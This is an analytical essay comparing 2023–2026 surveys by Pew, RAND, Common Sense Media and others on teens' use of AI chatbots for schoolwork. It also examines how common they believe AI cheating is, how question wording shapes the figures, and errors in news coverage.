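The rise between 2023 and 2024 is easy to interpret because both figures are for ChatGPT and Ipsos recruited both samples through parents on the same panel. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT* reports on a survey of 1,453 teens from 26 September to 23 October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Two-thirds had heard of it, and 19% of those, or 13% of all teens, had used it for schoolwork. Pew found that by fall 2024, 79% of all teens had heard of ChatGPT and 26% had used it for schoolwork.

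If those surveys had about the same margin of error as the 2025 one, the 13-point rise has a margin of error of a little under 4 points, so chance doesn't explain it.

Pew also published the rate of use among teens who had heard a lot about ChatGPT and among those who had heard a little, which together reproduce the totals:

2023: 23% × 36% + 44% × 10% ≈ 13%

2024: 32% × 56% + 47% × 18% ≈ 26%

In each line, the first product is for teens who had heard a lot and the second is for those who had heard a little. If the rates of use within each group had stayed at their 2023 levels, greater awareness would have raised the total to only about 16%. So most of the growth came from higher use among teens who already knew about ChatGPT. This split is rough because teens who use ChatGPT are likely to hear a lot about it as a result.

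### How much the new wording matters

Pew first asked about chatbots in general in 2025, so it has no earlier figure to compare with the 54%. But it also asked which chatbots teens use. Faverio and Sidoti report that 64% of teens used any chatbot and 59% used ChatGPT, so only about 5% used chatbots but not ChatGPT.

Of all chatbot users, 85% had used one for schoolwork. If ChatGPT users turned to ChatGPT for schoolwork at that same rate, the figure comparable with 2024 would be

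59% × 85% ≈ 50%

By this estimate, which is illustrative and not a survey result, growth in ChatGPT use accounts for about 24 points of the 28-point rise since 2024, and the broader question accounts for about 4.

The assumption that teens did their schoolwork with ChatGPT itself is the weak point, because some may use ChatGPT for fun and Gemini for school. But teens who don't use ChatGPT can account for no more than about 5 of the 54 points, so at least 49% of all teens both use ChatGPT and have used some chatbot for schoolwork. For the ChatGPT figure to have stayed at 26%, about 23% of all teens would have to use ChatGPT but do their schoolwork only with other chatbots. That is as many as use Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, for anything, so most of the rise is probably real.

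Another change in the questionnaire could have had the opposite effect, making the growth look slightly smaller than it was. In 2023, Pew asked the schoolwork question of all teens who had heard of ChatGPT, including any who had tried it and stopped. The 2025 question could have missed teens who had stopped using chatbots.

Use of ChatGPT for schoolwork therefore roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, from 26% to about 50%. The doubling is less certain for chatbots in general, because some teens in 2024 may have used only Gemini or Copilot for schoolwork, which would put that year's general figure above 26%.

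### RAND's homework series

RAND, a research organization, measured homework use twice in 2025, so its figures can be used to check for growth without the effect of Pew's change of wording. The figures come from RAND's American Youth Panel, which eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) describes as nationally representative. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports the results. The December survey covered 1,214 students aged 12 to 29, from middle school through college.

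Overall, the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. Prothero (2026), in *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*, reports that the share rose from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school. High school students most often used AI to brainstorm and to get better explanations of assignments (37% each), while middle school students most often used it to look up facts (32%).

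K-12 Dive gives the December figure for high school as 63%, not 60%, and the other numbers fit 63% better. MeriTalk SLG reports that middle and high school students drove the overall increase of 14 points, so use presumably rose less among college students. A figure of 60% would mean that use rose by 11 points in high school. If it rose by 16 points in middle school and by no more than 11 in college, middle school students would have to make up about 60% of the sample to produce the overall rise, which is hard to believe of a sample that runs up to age 29. A figure of 63% would mean a 14-point rise in high school, so middle school students would not need to be such a large share.

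The discrepancy matters little for the trend. If about a third of the 1,214 students were in high school, the margin of error for that group would be about 5 points even in a simple random sample. If the May sample was similar in size, the margin for the change between the two dates would be about 7 points, and the rises in both middle and high school are larger than that.

The measured growth may be slightly too low because a tenth grader in December is about five months younger than a tenth grader in May, and older students use AI more. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the panel, told Prothero that she expects younger students to use it "more and more".

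Pew's fieldwork fell between RAND's May and December surveys. If use rose steadily between those surveys, and about three in ten 13- to 17-year-olds are in middle school, RAND's figures imply that 52% or 53% of that age group used AI for homework in early October. Pew found 54%. The close match is partly luck, because RAND asked about AI of any kind, which should raise its figure, but only about homework, which should lower it.

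### Two surveys from October 2026

In October 2026 Common Sense Media published a survey of how 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 spend their free time, including time with television, games, social media and AI tools such as chatbots and companions. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 65% had used AI in their free time. This survey is separate from the organization's two surveys of schoolwork use earlier that year.

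Use starts early and rises quickly with age. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. Among all teens, the figure was 77%, and 47% used AI in their free time at least once a week. Only 11% of the teens who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot". One explanation the institute offers is that they treat AI as a tool, like a search engine or a word processor.

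None of these figures measures AI use for schoolwork. A teen who opens ChatGPT only to do chemistry homework might well say they don't use AI in their free time, so the share who use it for school could be higher than 77%.

News coverage paired this survey with another that did ask about school, so it is easy to think this one did too. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) also reported results from the JED Foundation, a mental health advocacy group, which surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot. NPR says nearly two-thirds used one "both for schoolwork and as companions", or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. This could mean that nearly two-thirds did each, or that nearly two-thirds did both, in which case the share who used one for schoolwork could be higher. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for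 schoolwork and emotional support*, puts the share for schoolwork at four out of five, but for teens, so the two figures may cover different ages.

The JED Foundation's result for emotional support shows how much wording can change a figure. Pew found that only 12% of teens had used a chatbot for "emotional support or advice", but JED's category is much wider. A 17-year-old told NPR that she has a chatbot help her put her tasks in order when she is overwhelmed by them. She would fit JED's description but might reasonably answer no to Pew's question.

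The 90% also looks high beside other surveys of the same ages. Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot. That survey wasn't limited to free-time use, so the limit can't explain why Common Sense Media's 65% is lower than the 90%. NPR describes JED's sample only as students in schools across the country. These students might not be typical if their schools were more interested in AI or mental health than others.

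### The surveys side by side

The table lists the surveys by date. Quotation marks show a survey's own wording, and the other entries in that column are descriptions. The results are shares of everyone in the age group, not just AI users.

| Survey | Dates | Ages | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2023 | 26 Sept.–23 Oct. 2023 | 13–17 | 1,453, through parents on Ipsos KnowledgePanel | Has used ChatGPT for schoolwork | 13% |
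| Pew 2024 | 18 Sept.–10 Oct. 2024 | 13–17 | 1,391, through parents on Ipsos KnowledgePanel | Has used ChatGPT for schoolwork | 26% |
| Pew 2025 | 25 Sept.–9 Oct. 2025 | 13–17 | 1,458, through parents on Ipsos KnowledgePanel | "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" (item: "Get help with schoolwork") | 54% |
| RAND | May and Dec. 2025 | 12–29, students | American Youth Panel, 1,214 in December | Uses AI for homework | 48%, then 62% (high school: 49%, then 60% or 63%) |
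| Common Sense Media, by SSRS | 18–26 March 2026 | 9–17 | 1,204, through parents on SSRS Opinion Panel | "How often do you use AI for…?" (item: "Help with schoolwork or homework") | 73% (ages 13–17: about 83%) |
| Common Sense Media, by NORC | April–May 2026 | Teens | 1,017, nationally representative | Uses AI for schoolwork | 70% |
| Common Sense Media, free time | Results in Oct. 2026 | 9–17 | 1,211, nationally representative | Has used AI in free time | 65% (teens: 77%) |
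| JED Foundation | Results in Oct. 2026 | 9–17 | 5,500, students in schools | Uses a chatbot for schoolwork | Nearly two-thirds |

I calculated the two figures for the March 2026 survey, because Common Sense Media published schoolwork use as a share of AI users. It found that 86% of children used AI and 85% of those had used it for schoolwork, so about 73% of all children had done so. The same calculation gives 60% for ages 9 to 12, 81% for ages 13 to 15 and 86% for ages 16 and 17. Assuming about equal numbers of children at each age, the average for ages 13 to 17 is about 83%.

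### Why the results differ

That 83% is 29 points above Pew's figure for the same ages, though the two surveys were only about six months apart. Much of the gap probably comes from what counted as AI. Common Sense Media asked about any type of AI, and three-quarters of the children had used or interacted with AI summaries in search results, which appear whether or not anyone asks for them.

The same survey also reports use of chatbots alone, which allows an estimate of how much this matters. Chatbots were used by 71% of teens aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17, or about 73% overall. If 85% of those users had used a chatbot for schoolwork, as in Pew's survey, that would be about 62% of all teens. Growth, sampling and other differences would then explain 8 points of the gap between the two surveys, and the broader definition and the form of the question would explain the other 21.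 This is again only an illustration, because Common Sense Media didn't publish schoolwork use for chatbots separately.

The form of the question may have contributed. Pew asked for a yes or no, while the March survey asked children how often they used AI for schoolwork and offered "less than once a month" as an answer. Asking "how often" makes some use seem normal, and a teen who might not answer yes after using AI for one worksheet can choose "less than once a month" instead. Of all the children who used AI, 12% said they used it for schoolwork less than once a month.

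NORC's result of 70% came a month or two after the 83%, but the lower figure isn't evidence that use fell. For the NORC survey, Common Sense Media defined an AI tool as a website or app that simulates human intelligence to do things such as solve problems or generate content. A teen reading that definition could easily not think of the summary at the top of a Google search.

"Homework" is narrower than "schoolwork". A student who uses a chatbot only during a history lesson could truthfully tell RAND that they don't use AI for homework, whereas NORC told its respondents that use in class counted too. But RAND asked about "AI", which is broader than "chatbots", and this may have offset the narrower wording. In RAND's December survey, 61% of high school students used chatbots and 60% or 63% used AI for homework. In Pew's survey, use for schoolwork was 10 points lower than chatbot use overall.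 Either nearly every high school student who uses chatbots uses them for homework, or some of RAND's respondents were counting other kinds of AI.

Results should also depend on whether a survey asks about past or current use. Pew's "have you ever used" counts a single attempt from years ago, as long as the teen still uses chatbots for something. News reports describe RAND's result as the share *using* AI for homework, which suggests current use, but a student who did so twice last spring could answer yes or no.

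Age has a more predictable effect. Including 9- to 12-year-olds lowers the March 2026 figure from about 83% to 73%. Including college students raises RAND's total, which was 62% in December even though the figure for middle school students was only 46%. Neither total is a good match for Pew's 54%. RAND's middle and high school results are a closer match, but middle school includes 12-year-olds, whom Pew didn't survey.

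Survey dates matter most when use is rising as quickly as it was in 2025. RAND's overall figure grew by 14 points in seven months, or about 2 points a month, so surveys asking identical questions in the spring and fall of the same year could differ by 10 points. Results from different surveys still should not be joined into one trend line, because their questions differ. In fall 2024, Pew found that about a quarter of ninth and tenth graders and 31% of 11th and 12th graders had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. RAND's figure for high school students in May 2025, which covered AI of any kind, was 49%. Some of the gap of about 20 points must come from that broader scope.

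The effect of sampling is the hardest to isolate. SSRS (2026) invited children through parents on its panel, much as Ipsos did for Pew, so both samples depended on parents who were willing to involve their children. Pew and RAND can be roughly compared on chatbot use. In fall 2025, Pew found that 57% of 13- and 14-year-olds and 68% of 15- to 17-year-olds used chatbots. RAND's figures were lower, at 49% in middle school and 61% in high school, even though it surveyed students about two months later, in December. Each of RAND's groups included younger students than Pew's corresponding group, which could explain part of the gap. The rest could be due to differences in the panels or questions, or to chance, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

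## How common teens think AI cheating is at their school

Pew asked teens how often, as far as they knew, students at their school "use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots to cheat" on schoolwork. McClain and colleagues published the answers on two bases.

| Answer | Share of those who received the question | Share of all teens |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely often | 15% | 13% |
| Very often | 24% | 21% |
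| Somewhat often | 28% | 25% |
| Rarely | 12% | 10% |
| Never | 4% | 3% |
| Not sure | 17% | 15% |
| Did not receive the question | – | 12% |

The first three answers add up to 59% of all teens, or 67% of the 1,256 who were asked the question. The first figure is lower because it includes the 12% of teens Pew didn't ask (5% had heard nothing about chatbots, and about 7% are homeschooled). The 67% is the better guide to opinion inside schools, because homeschooled teens have no schoolmates to report on. Leaving out the teens who were not sure raises it to 81% (67 ÷ 83).

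These figures measure how common teens think cheating is, not the share of students who cheat. For example, 59% of teens think other students cheat at least somewhat often, but that figure could be the same whether 30 students in a school cheat or 300.

### How often, but not how many

A student's answer about how often cheating happens at their school doesn't show how many students cheat. If 50 students in a school of 1,000 each use a chatbot to cheat twice a week, that makes 100 cases a week, or 20 every school day. A student there could fairly answer "very often", although 95% of students never cheat. If all 1,000 students instead cheated once each in a 180-day school year, there would be fewer than six cases a day, and a student could fairly answer "rarely".

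School size also affects how many cases of cheating a teen could hear about. If students cheat at the same rate, a school of 2,000 has twice as many cases as a school of 1,000.

The market research outlet YPulse pointed out that Pew also let teens decide what counts as cheating. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that 45% of students in RAND's survey thought getting direct answers to homework from AI was cheating. Two teens who watched the same classmate copy an answer from ChatGPT could therefore truthfully give Pew opposite answers.

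### Three answers that mean "often"

Pew offered five answers besides "not sure". Three contain the word "often", and the other two are "rarely" and "never". A teen who thinks cheating happens now and then had no answer that fit and had to choose between "somewhat often", which counts toward the 59%, and "rarely", which doesn't.

People who are unsure tend to look for clues in the question. In *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use*, Pape (2012) reviewed research on how young people judge each other's drinking and drug use. Pape notes that respondents who have to guess may assume that the middle of the scale represents the usual frequency in the population. On Pew's scale, the middle is "somewhat often". A teen who guessed this way would be counted in the 59%, but would not have been if the middle answer had been "sometimes".

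The answers of the 25% of teens who chose "somewhat often" depend most on the scale. Without them, the headline figure would be 34%. If half of them would have preferred "sometimes", it would be a little under 50%. These figures are hypothetical, because Pew did not publish results from any other version of the scale.

Pape also warns that respondents can infer an answer from the question itself. For example, respondents asked how much other students drink on each day of the week may infer that daily drinking is common. Asking "how often" students cheat could similarly suggest that they do, though including "never" as an option should weaken that effect.

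Pew did take some precautions. It rotated the five answers, as it did for the question on helpfulness, though that doesn't change how many answers fall on each side. The "not sure" option also helped, and 17% of the teens who received the question chose it. Almost none of the studies that Pape reviewed offered that option, so their respondents had to guess or skip the question.

McClain and colleagues describe the result in looser terms than the questionnaire's. A chart heading describes the 59% as teens who think cheating happens "at least sometimes", which is weaker than the questionnaire's "somewhat often". The text calls cheating "a regular occurrence", which is arguably stronger.

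### Why chatbot users report more cheating

Among teens who have used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% think students at their school use them to cheat at least somewhat often. McClain and colleagues don't give the figure for the remaining teens, but it can be estimated:

1. Teens who have used chatbots for schoolwork are 54% of all teens, and 54% × 76% ≈ 41%. So about 41% of all teens are users who think cheating happens at least somewhat often.
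2. The total for all teens is 59%, which leaves 18% who think so but have not used chatbots for schoolwork.
3. The teens who have not used chatbots for schoolwork are 46% of the total, and 18 ÷ 46 ≈ 39%.

The 37-point gap between 76% and 39% is overstated, because the 46% of teens used to calculate the second figure includes some who were never asked the question. If all the skipped teens belong in that group, only 34% of all teens are nonusers who were asked (46 − 12). The 39% then becomes about 53% (18 ÷ 34), and the gap shrinks to 23 points.

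Rounding could move the 39% and the 53% by two or three points. Homeschooled teens add more uncertainty, because some of them surely use chatbots for schoolwork. If they do so at the same rate as other teens who have heard of chatbots (57%), homeschooled teens who use chatbots for schoolwork make up about 4% of all teens. McClain and colleagues don't say whether the 76% includes this group, and the gap depends heavily on whether it does.

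| Who counts | Users | Other teens | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including teens Pew skipped | 76% | 39% | 37 |
| Only teens who received the question, if no homeschooled teens are users | 76% | 53% | 23 |
| Only teens who received the question, if the 76% already leaves out homeschooled users | 76% | 55% | 21 |
| Only teens who received the question, if the 76% includes homeschooled users | 82% | 47% | 35 |

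The choice of base may therefore explain anywhere from hardly any to almost half of the apparent gap. A real difference remains in every row, because the gap always exceeds its margin of error of about 7 points.

Some of that difference may come from nonusers being more likely to have no opinion. Pape analyzed a Norwegian survey that asked 15- and 16-year-olds whether it was true that about half of their age group had used cannabis. Of those who had never tried it, 42% said they didn't know, compared with 18% of those who had. If the same ratio held in Pew's survey, about 26% of nonusers and 11% of users would have answered "not sure". Among teens with an opinion, about 72% of nonusers and 86% of users would then think cheating happens at least somewhat often, and the gap would shrink from 23 points to 14.

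Teens who use AI may also know more about how their classmates use it. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 computing students, most of whom hid their AI use from instructors and classmates by, for example, closing tabs or dimming their screens. But eight were comfortable telling close friends, or using AI where others were already doing so openly. If teenagers behave the same way, students who use ChatGPT will see and hear about AI use that students who avoid it won't. However, these were a small group of university students in one subject, and the interviews also suggest that even users see only part of their classmates' AI use.

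Another possibility is that teens assume others act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) applies the idea to programming students who work in pairs, where a student who doesn't know how much a partner uses AI may guess based on their own use.

There is some evidence of false consensus among adults. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people who used chatbots to write messages gave higher estimates of how many others did so, with correlations of at least 0.20 (0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one). They were estimating the habits of the US population, which chatbot users have little inside knowledge of, so false consensus is a more likely explanation than better information. Pew's 23-point gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24, so false consensus of ordinary strength could produce it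 even if chatbot users had no better information than other teens.

But for this explanation to apply to Pew's teens, they would have to infer from their own use that other people cheat, not just that other people use AI, as the adults did. A teen who asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis, and sees nothing wrong with that, has no obvious reason to conclude that classmates cheat. The explanation works better for teens who think some of their own use is cheating, but Pew published nothing on how many do.

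Believing that cheating is common could also lead teens to cheat, because a teen who thinks everyone else does it may feel pressure to use a chatbot to keep up. *Students' Perceptions of Self and Peers Predict Self-Reports of Cheating*, by Johnson and Olbricht, found a link between how common first-year engineering students thought cheating was and whether they admitted to it. That link is consistent with any of these explanations.

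The order of the questions may also have widened the gap, because only users had just answered questions about using chatbots for their own schoolwork. Pape describes a study by Melson and colleagues in which adolescents were far more likely to say that their peers drank if the survey also asked about their own drinking. A similar effect here would have raised only the figure for users.

The best test would compare users and nonusers at the same school, where the true amount of cheating is the same for both. Pew's sample is spread too thinly across the country for this comparison. The published evidence gives no reason to trust users' answers more than nonusers'.

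### Whether students overestimate their peers

People seem to overestimate dishonesty in studies where researchers can check their guesses. *Beliefs versus Reality*, by Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad, combined 31 comparisons between the share of people who lied and the share others expected to lie. On average, participants' estimates were 13.6 percentage points too high. About 64% of participants overestimated by at least five points, and 25% underestimated.

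Most of the tests used a die, as Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie*, explains. Participants silently guessed a number, watched a roll and earned a small bonus if they said they had guessed right. Nobody could tell whether a particular person lied, but with a six-sided die only one in six guesses should be right. If 30% of those who guess wrong lie about it, the share claiming success will be

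1/6 + 30% × 5/6 ≈ 42%

Running this calculation backward from the share of participants who claim success gives the rate of lying without anyone having to confess. About 30% of participants in these experiments cheated. Both those who cheated and those who didn't overestimated how common cheating was, so the overestimate can't come only from cheaters assuming others are like them.

The participants were US adults recruited online, and they were judging strangers. Teens could be more accurate about their schoolmates because they have known them for years, but they can still be wrong about each other. Stanford News (2015) reports research in which adolescents overestimated how much many of their peers drank, used drugs and had sex, and underestimated how much those peers studied.

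In surveys about cheating in education, far more students usually say that others cheat than admit to cheating themselves. In *Self-Reported Academic Misconduct among Medical Students*, 10.5% admitted to taking unauthorized material into an exam, while 66.5% thought fellow students did so. The survey covered 37 kinds of misconduct, and for each one, more students thought others did it than admitted to it themselves.

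A 2009 Benenson Strategy Group poll of 1,013 US students in grades 7 to 12 found a similar gap. Of all the students polled, 65% said others at their school cheated with phones, while about 29% admitted doing so themselves. Common Sense Media announced the results in *35% of Teens Admit to Using Cell Phones to Cheat* (2009), but the 35% is a share of the 846 teens who had cell phones, according to eSchool News' *Students say using tech to cheat isn’t cheating* (2009).

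These gaps can arise even if no one exaggerates, because dozens of students can know about one student's cheating. If 10.5% of a class of 200 medical students take notes into an exam, that is 21 people, and all 200 could correctly say that fellow students do it. Similarly, Pew's 59% could be far above the share of students who cheat even if no teen is mistaken.

Studies that ask students to estimate how many of their peers use AI allow a fairer comparison, although they concern use and not cheating. Their results are mixed:

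- At Middlebury College, students thought that 65.2% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) puts the actual share at 61.6%, but that includes occasional users, so students may have overestimated regular use by more than those figures suggest.
- In *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), 148 programming students rated their own use for assignments at 3.5 out of 5 on average and their peers' at 4.3.
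- In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), about 75% of students had used AI for homework at least occasionally. Only half of the students put the share among their peers that high, so many underestimated it.
- *Blissful (A)Ignorance* also found underestimation. Adults thought 42.4% of the US population had ever used a chatbot for writing messages, but 45.7% of the sample had done so in the previous two weeks.

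Each of these studies relies on what people say about their own AI use. If people hide some of it, their peers' estimates may be closer to the truth than their own answers. Alex Kale, Yier Ling and Alex Imas favor this explanation for the results of a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. According to the university's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, about 60% of students said they used AI, but students put use among their peers at 90%. Kale and his colleagues then asked another group of undergraduates to explain the difference, and these students mostly cited shame and the fear of seeming incompetent.

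KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* gives the size of this second group as 98 and offers a rival explanation, that students notice AI everywhere on campus and overestimate how many use it. The students' opinions can't show which explanation is right. KQED also describes the 90% differently, as the share of students who believe the average student uses AI. If that description is correct, there may be no contradiction, because when 60% of students use AI, the typical student does use it.

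Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used an indirect survey method and found that Vietnamese undergraduates hide AI cheating when asked about it directly. Students may see cheating that teachers miss, since a teacher gets only the finished essay while a friend may have watched ChatGPT write it.

Pape argues more broadly that researchers have exaggerated how much young people misjudge each other. Heavy drinkers, for instance, may be less likely to answer surveys, which can make students' accurate beliefs about their peers' drinking look inflated. Pape's Norwegian data also show that teenagers can underestimate what their peers do. Among senior high school students, 14% had used cannabis, but 67% thought that no more than 10% of students their age in their municipality had.

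Yet Pape also reports a pattern that gives reason to doubt the estimates of Pew's respondents. Young people overestimate their friends' drinking only modestly, but they overestimate the drinking of a distant group, such as "other students", by much more. Pew asked about everyone at the school, and a teen at a large high school will barely know most of them.

Teens probably overestimate cheating somewhat, judging by the experiments in which researchers could check the answers. But the 13.6-point overestimate from those experiments can't be subtracted from Pew's 59%. People in the experiments estimated a percentage, while teens in Pew's survey gave answers like "somewhat often," which can't be checked against an actual rate. The 59% is good evidence that most teens regard AI cheating as a familiar part of school, but it is a poor measure of how much cheating happens.

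### Mistakes in news coverage

In Education Week, Prothero wrote that a third of students say AI cheating happens "extremely often", but the correct figure is 13%. The third presumably came from Pew's chart, which combines "extremely often" and "very often" into a single share of 34%. Education Week corrected the article in April 2026 to say that Pew had conducted the survey, but did not correct the figure.

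The New York Times article that The Star republished says nearly 60% of teens told Pew that students cheat "very often" or "somewhat often". Those two answers account for only 46% of teens. The full total of 59% includes the 13% who said "extremely often". Small's article in Entrepreneur also leaves out that answer. Both articles give the right total, but readers can't tell that some teens gave a stronger answer.

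The headline on Small's article is more misleading. It says that 60% of teens call AI cheating "normal" at their school, but the quoted word appears in neither Pew's question nor its answers. Something can happen often without being normal in the sense of accepted or typical. Teens may say that fights break out very often at their school and still think that fighting is wrong and that few students do it.

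The headline also says that cheating is "now" normal, and McClain and colleagues write that many teens think it "has become" a regular feature of student life. Both phrases imply a change over time, but Pew's topline has results for this question only from fall 2025, so it can't show whether teens would have reported less cheating a year earlier.

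## Which uses of AI teens count as cheating

Pew's February 2026 report has no question about which uses of AI teens regard as cheating, and Pew had not released one by early December. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, describe the only published question from the 2025 survey on acceptable uses, which went to parents. Colleen McClain told Courthouse News that Pew would be interested in tracking which uses become more or less acceptable to both groups, so a later survey may return to the subject. (The same article gives 74% as the share of parents who are okay with chatbot help for schoolwork. Pew's figure is 58%.)

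Other surveys do cover teens' views, including two of Pew's own from 2023 and 2024. In all of them, most teens see nothing wrong with using AI to explore a topic, and far fewer approve of having it write an essay. The results differ on many of the uses in between, partly because the survey questions were different.

### A line that students draw for themselves

Michael Robb of Common Sense Media told Prothero that nobody yet has a good idea of how to tell cheating from appropriate use. He doubts schools have policies that draw this distinction, and he suspects "kids are just filling in the gaps themselves". Some students may not think they are cheating, he said, even though they would probably be abusing a chatbot "under some more objective measure".

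Robb's trouble judging ChatGPT's help with his son's math problem shows why it is hard to decide which uses count as cheating. The same step-by-step solution may have taught the boy the method if he was stuck, but if he could have found the first step himself, it did the part of the problem that he was supposed to practice.

Robb didn't say what the more objective measure would be. It could be the purpose of the assignment, since help that replaces the skill a teacher wants students to practice defeats that purpose even if no one has banned it. But students often don't know the purpose, and a teacher may have several. Robb said teachers or administrators should set clear rules.

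### Pew's questions from 2023 and 2024

Pew asked teens who had heard of ChatGPT, "Do you think it's acceptable for students to use ChatGPT for…", followed by three tasks in random order. For each task, teens could answer acceptable, not acceptable or not sure. The Pew Research Center (2025) topline has the results for both years.

| Task | Year | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
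| Researching new topics | 2023 | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| | 2024 | 68% | 12% | 19% |
| Solving math problems | 2023 | 39% | 36% | 24% |
| | 2024 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Writing essays | 2023 | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| | 2024 | 23% | 54% | 23% |

No answer changed by more than three points. If the 2023 survey was about as precise as the 2024 one, the margin of error for each change is roughly five points, so all of the differences could be due to chance. A small shift in opinion could also have gone undetected.

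Over the same year, the share of all teens who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled. Among teens who had heard of ChatGPT (the group in the table), it rose from 19% to 34%.

Pew's published articles make the comparison over time harder than it needs to be. The 2023 article gives shares of teens who had heard of ChatGPT, while the 2024 article gives shares of all teens:

| Task, 2024 | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Not sure | Had not heard of ChatGPT |
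|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching new topics | 54% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| Solving math problems | 29% | 28% | 21% | 21% |
| Writing essays | 18% | 42% | 18% | 21% |

Neither apparent change in approval of ChatGPT for research reflects a shift in opinion. Between the two articles, the figure fell from 69% to 54%, but the first covers only teens who had heard of ChatGPT and the second covers all teens. Among all teens, approval rose from 47% to 54%, because more teens had heard of ChatGPT by 2024 and Pew therefore asked more of them the question. For essays, the shares of all teens who approved and who disapproved both rose by four points.

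The stable averages might still hide some change, because the group who received the question changed too. Teens who had heard a lot about ChatGPT were more accepting than those who had heard a little. In 2023, the Pew Research Center found that 54% of the first group and 32% of the second accepted its use for math. The first group grew from about 34% to 41% of those who had heard of ChatGPT. If opinion within each group had stayed the same, overall acceptance for math in 2024 would have been

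41% × 54% + 59% × 32% ≈ 41%

It was 37%. That gap is also within the margin of error, but it doesn't suggest that familiarity with ChatGPT was making teens more permissive.

In 2023, 69% of teens who had heard of ChatGPT said it was acceptable to use it for research, but only 19% had used it for schoolwork. Use could therefore have more than tripled without any change in teens' views of what was acceptable.

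In fall 2025, 43% of all teens had used a chatbot for help solving a math problem, more than the 29% who had said a year earlier that using ChatGPT for math was acceptable. This doesn't show that teens were acting against their own principles. In 2024, another 21% were unsure and 21% had not heard of ChatGPT, and many of those teens may have since come to accept it. Pew also added the word "help" in 2025, which makes the task sound less like cheating.

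### What the tasks leave open

In 2024, teens were less sure about math than about the other two tasks, and those who had an opinion were split almost evenly. They may have disagreed partly because they imagined different kinds of help.

"Writing essays" is less ambiguous, but a teen could still have taken it to include help with an outline. In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, the researcher Pope described 2023 surveys that asked about the stages of writing separately. Many students thought AI should be acceptable for "starter" purposes, such as explaining a concept or generating ideas for a paper, but the vast majority said a chatbot should never write a whole paper. The 20% of teens who accepted ChatGPT for essays that year may include some who would have objected to handing in its text.

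### RAND's questions about cheating

In the December 2025 survey behind the report by Schwartz and Diliberti, RAND explicitly asked students whether using AI for particular tasks was "cheating." eSchool News gives the results for four tasks. The result for a fifth, writing, comes from *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia.

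| Using AI for | Main published answer | Share | All other answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers to homework | Cheating | 45% | 55% |
| Understanding an assignment | Not cheating | Nearly 80% | Just over 20% |
| Brainstorming ideas | Not cheating | 72% | 28% |
| Looking up facts | Not cheating | 67% | 33% |
| Writing | "It depends" | About half | About half |

Based on the last column, at most 28% of students called brainstorming cheating, and the true share is probably lower because some of that 28% will have said it depends. For homework answers, the other 55% includes both students who saw no cheating and students who thought it depends.

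Prothero describes students' definition of cheating as "fairly narrow", which is right if most of those 55% said that getting answers is not cheating. If most said that it depends, their definition is conditional rather than narrow. "It depends" is a sensible answer, because getting the answer to a practice problem after attempting it is much like checking the back of a math textbook, as students have long done, while copying 20 answers into a graded worksheet is not.

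Prothero also calls homework answers the one exception to a pattern in which most students see no cheating. Writing looks like a second exception, because if about half of students said that it depends, a majority could hardly have said that it isn't cheating.

Slightly fewer students said that using AI to look up facts isn't cheating than said the same of brainstorming, even though students have looked up facts with search engines for decades. One possible explanation is that on many worksheets the facts are the answers. A seventh grader asked to name the three branches of government can't look up the fact without also getting the answer.

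These figures include college students, and RAND did not publish separate results for middle and high school. College students use AI more and may judge it differently. If they made up 40% of the sample and were 10 points less likely than younger students to call getting answers cheating, the figure for younger students would be 49% instead of 45%. If they were 10 points more likely, it would be 41%. The 45% is therefore a reasonable guide to teens' views, but it isn't precise enough to show whether a majority think getting answers is cheating.

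### Encouraged or unethical

Common Sense Media asked a much broader question for a report published in March 2026. The polling firm Lake Research Partners surveyed 1,100 children aged 12 to 17 and, separately, 1,244 parents in November 2025. *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) gives the results.

| View of using AI for school assignments | Ages 12 to 17 | Parents |
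|---|---|---|
| Innovative, and schools should encourage it | 52% | 32% |
| Unethical, and it should carry consequences | 34% | 52% |
| Neither of these | 14% | 16% |

The parents' answers are nearly the reverse of the teens'. But each statement combines two claims. A teen may think that using AI for assignments is harmless without thinking that schools should encourage it, or think it wrong without wanting anyone punished. Anyone with a mixed view like these had to choose the closer statement or neither, so the results may make opinion look more polarized than it is.

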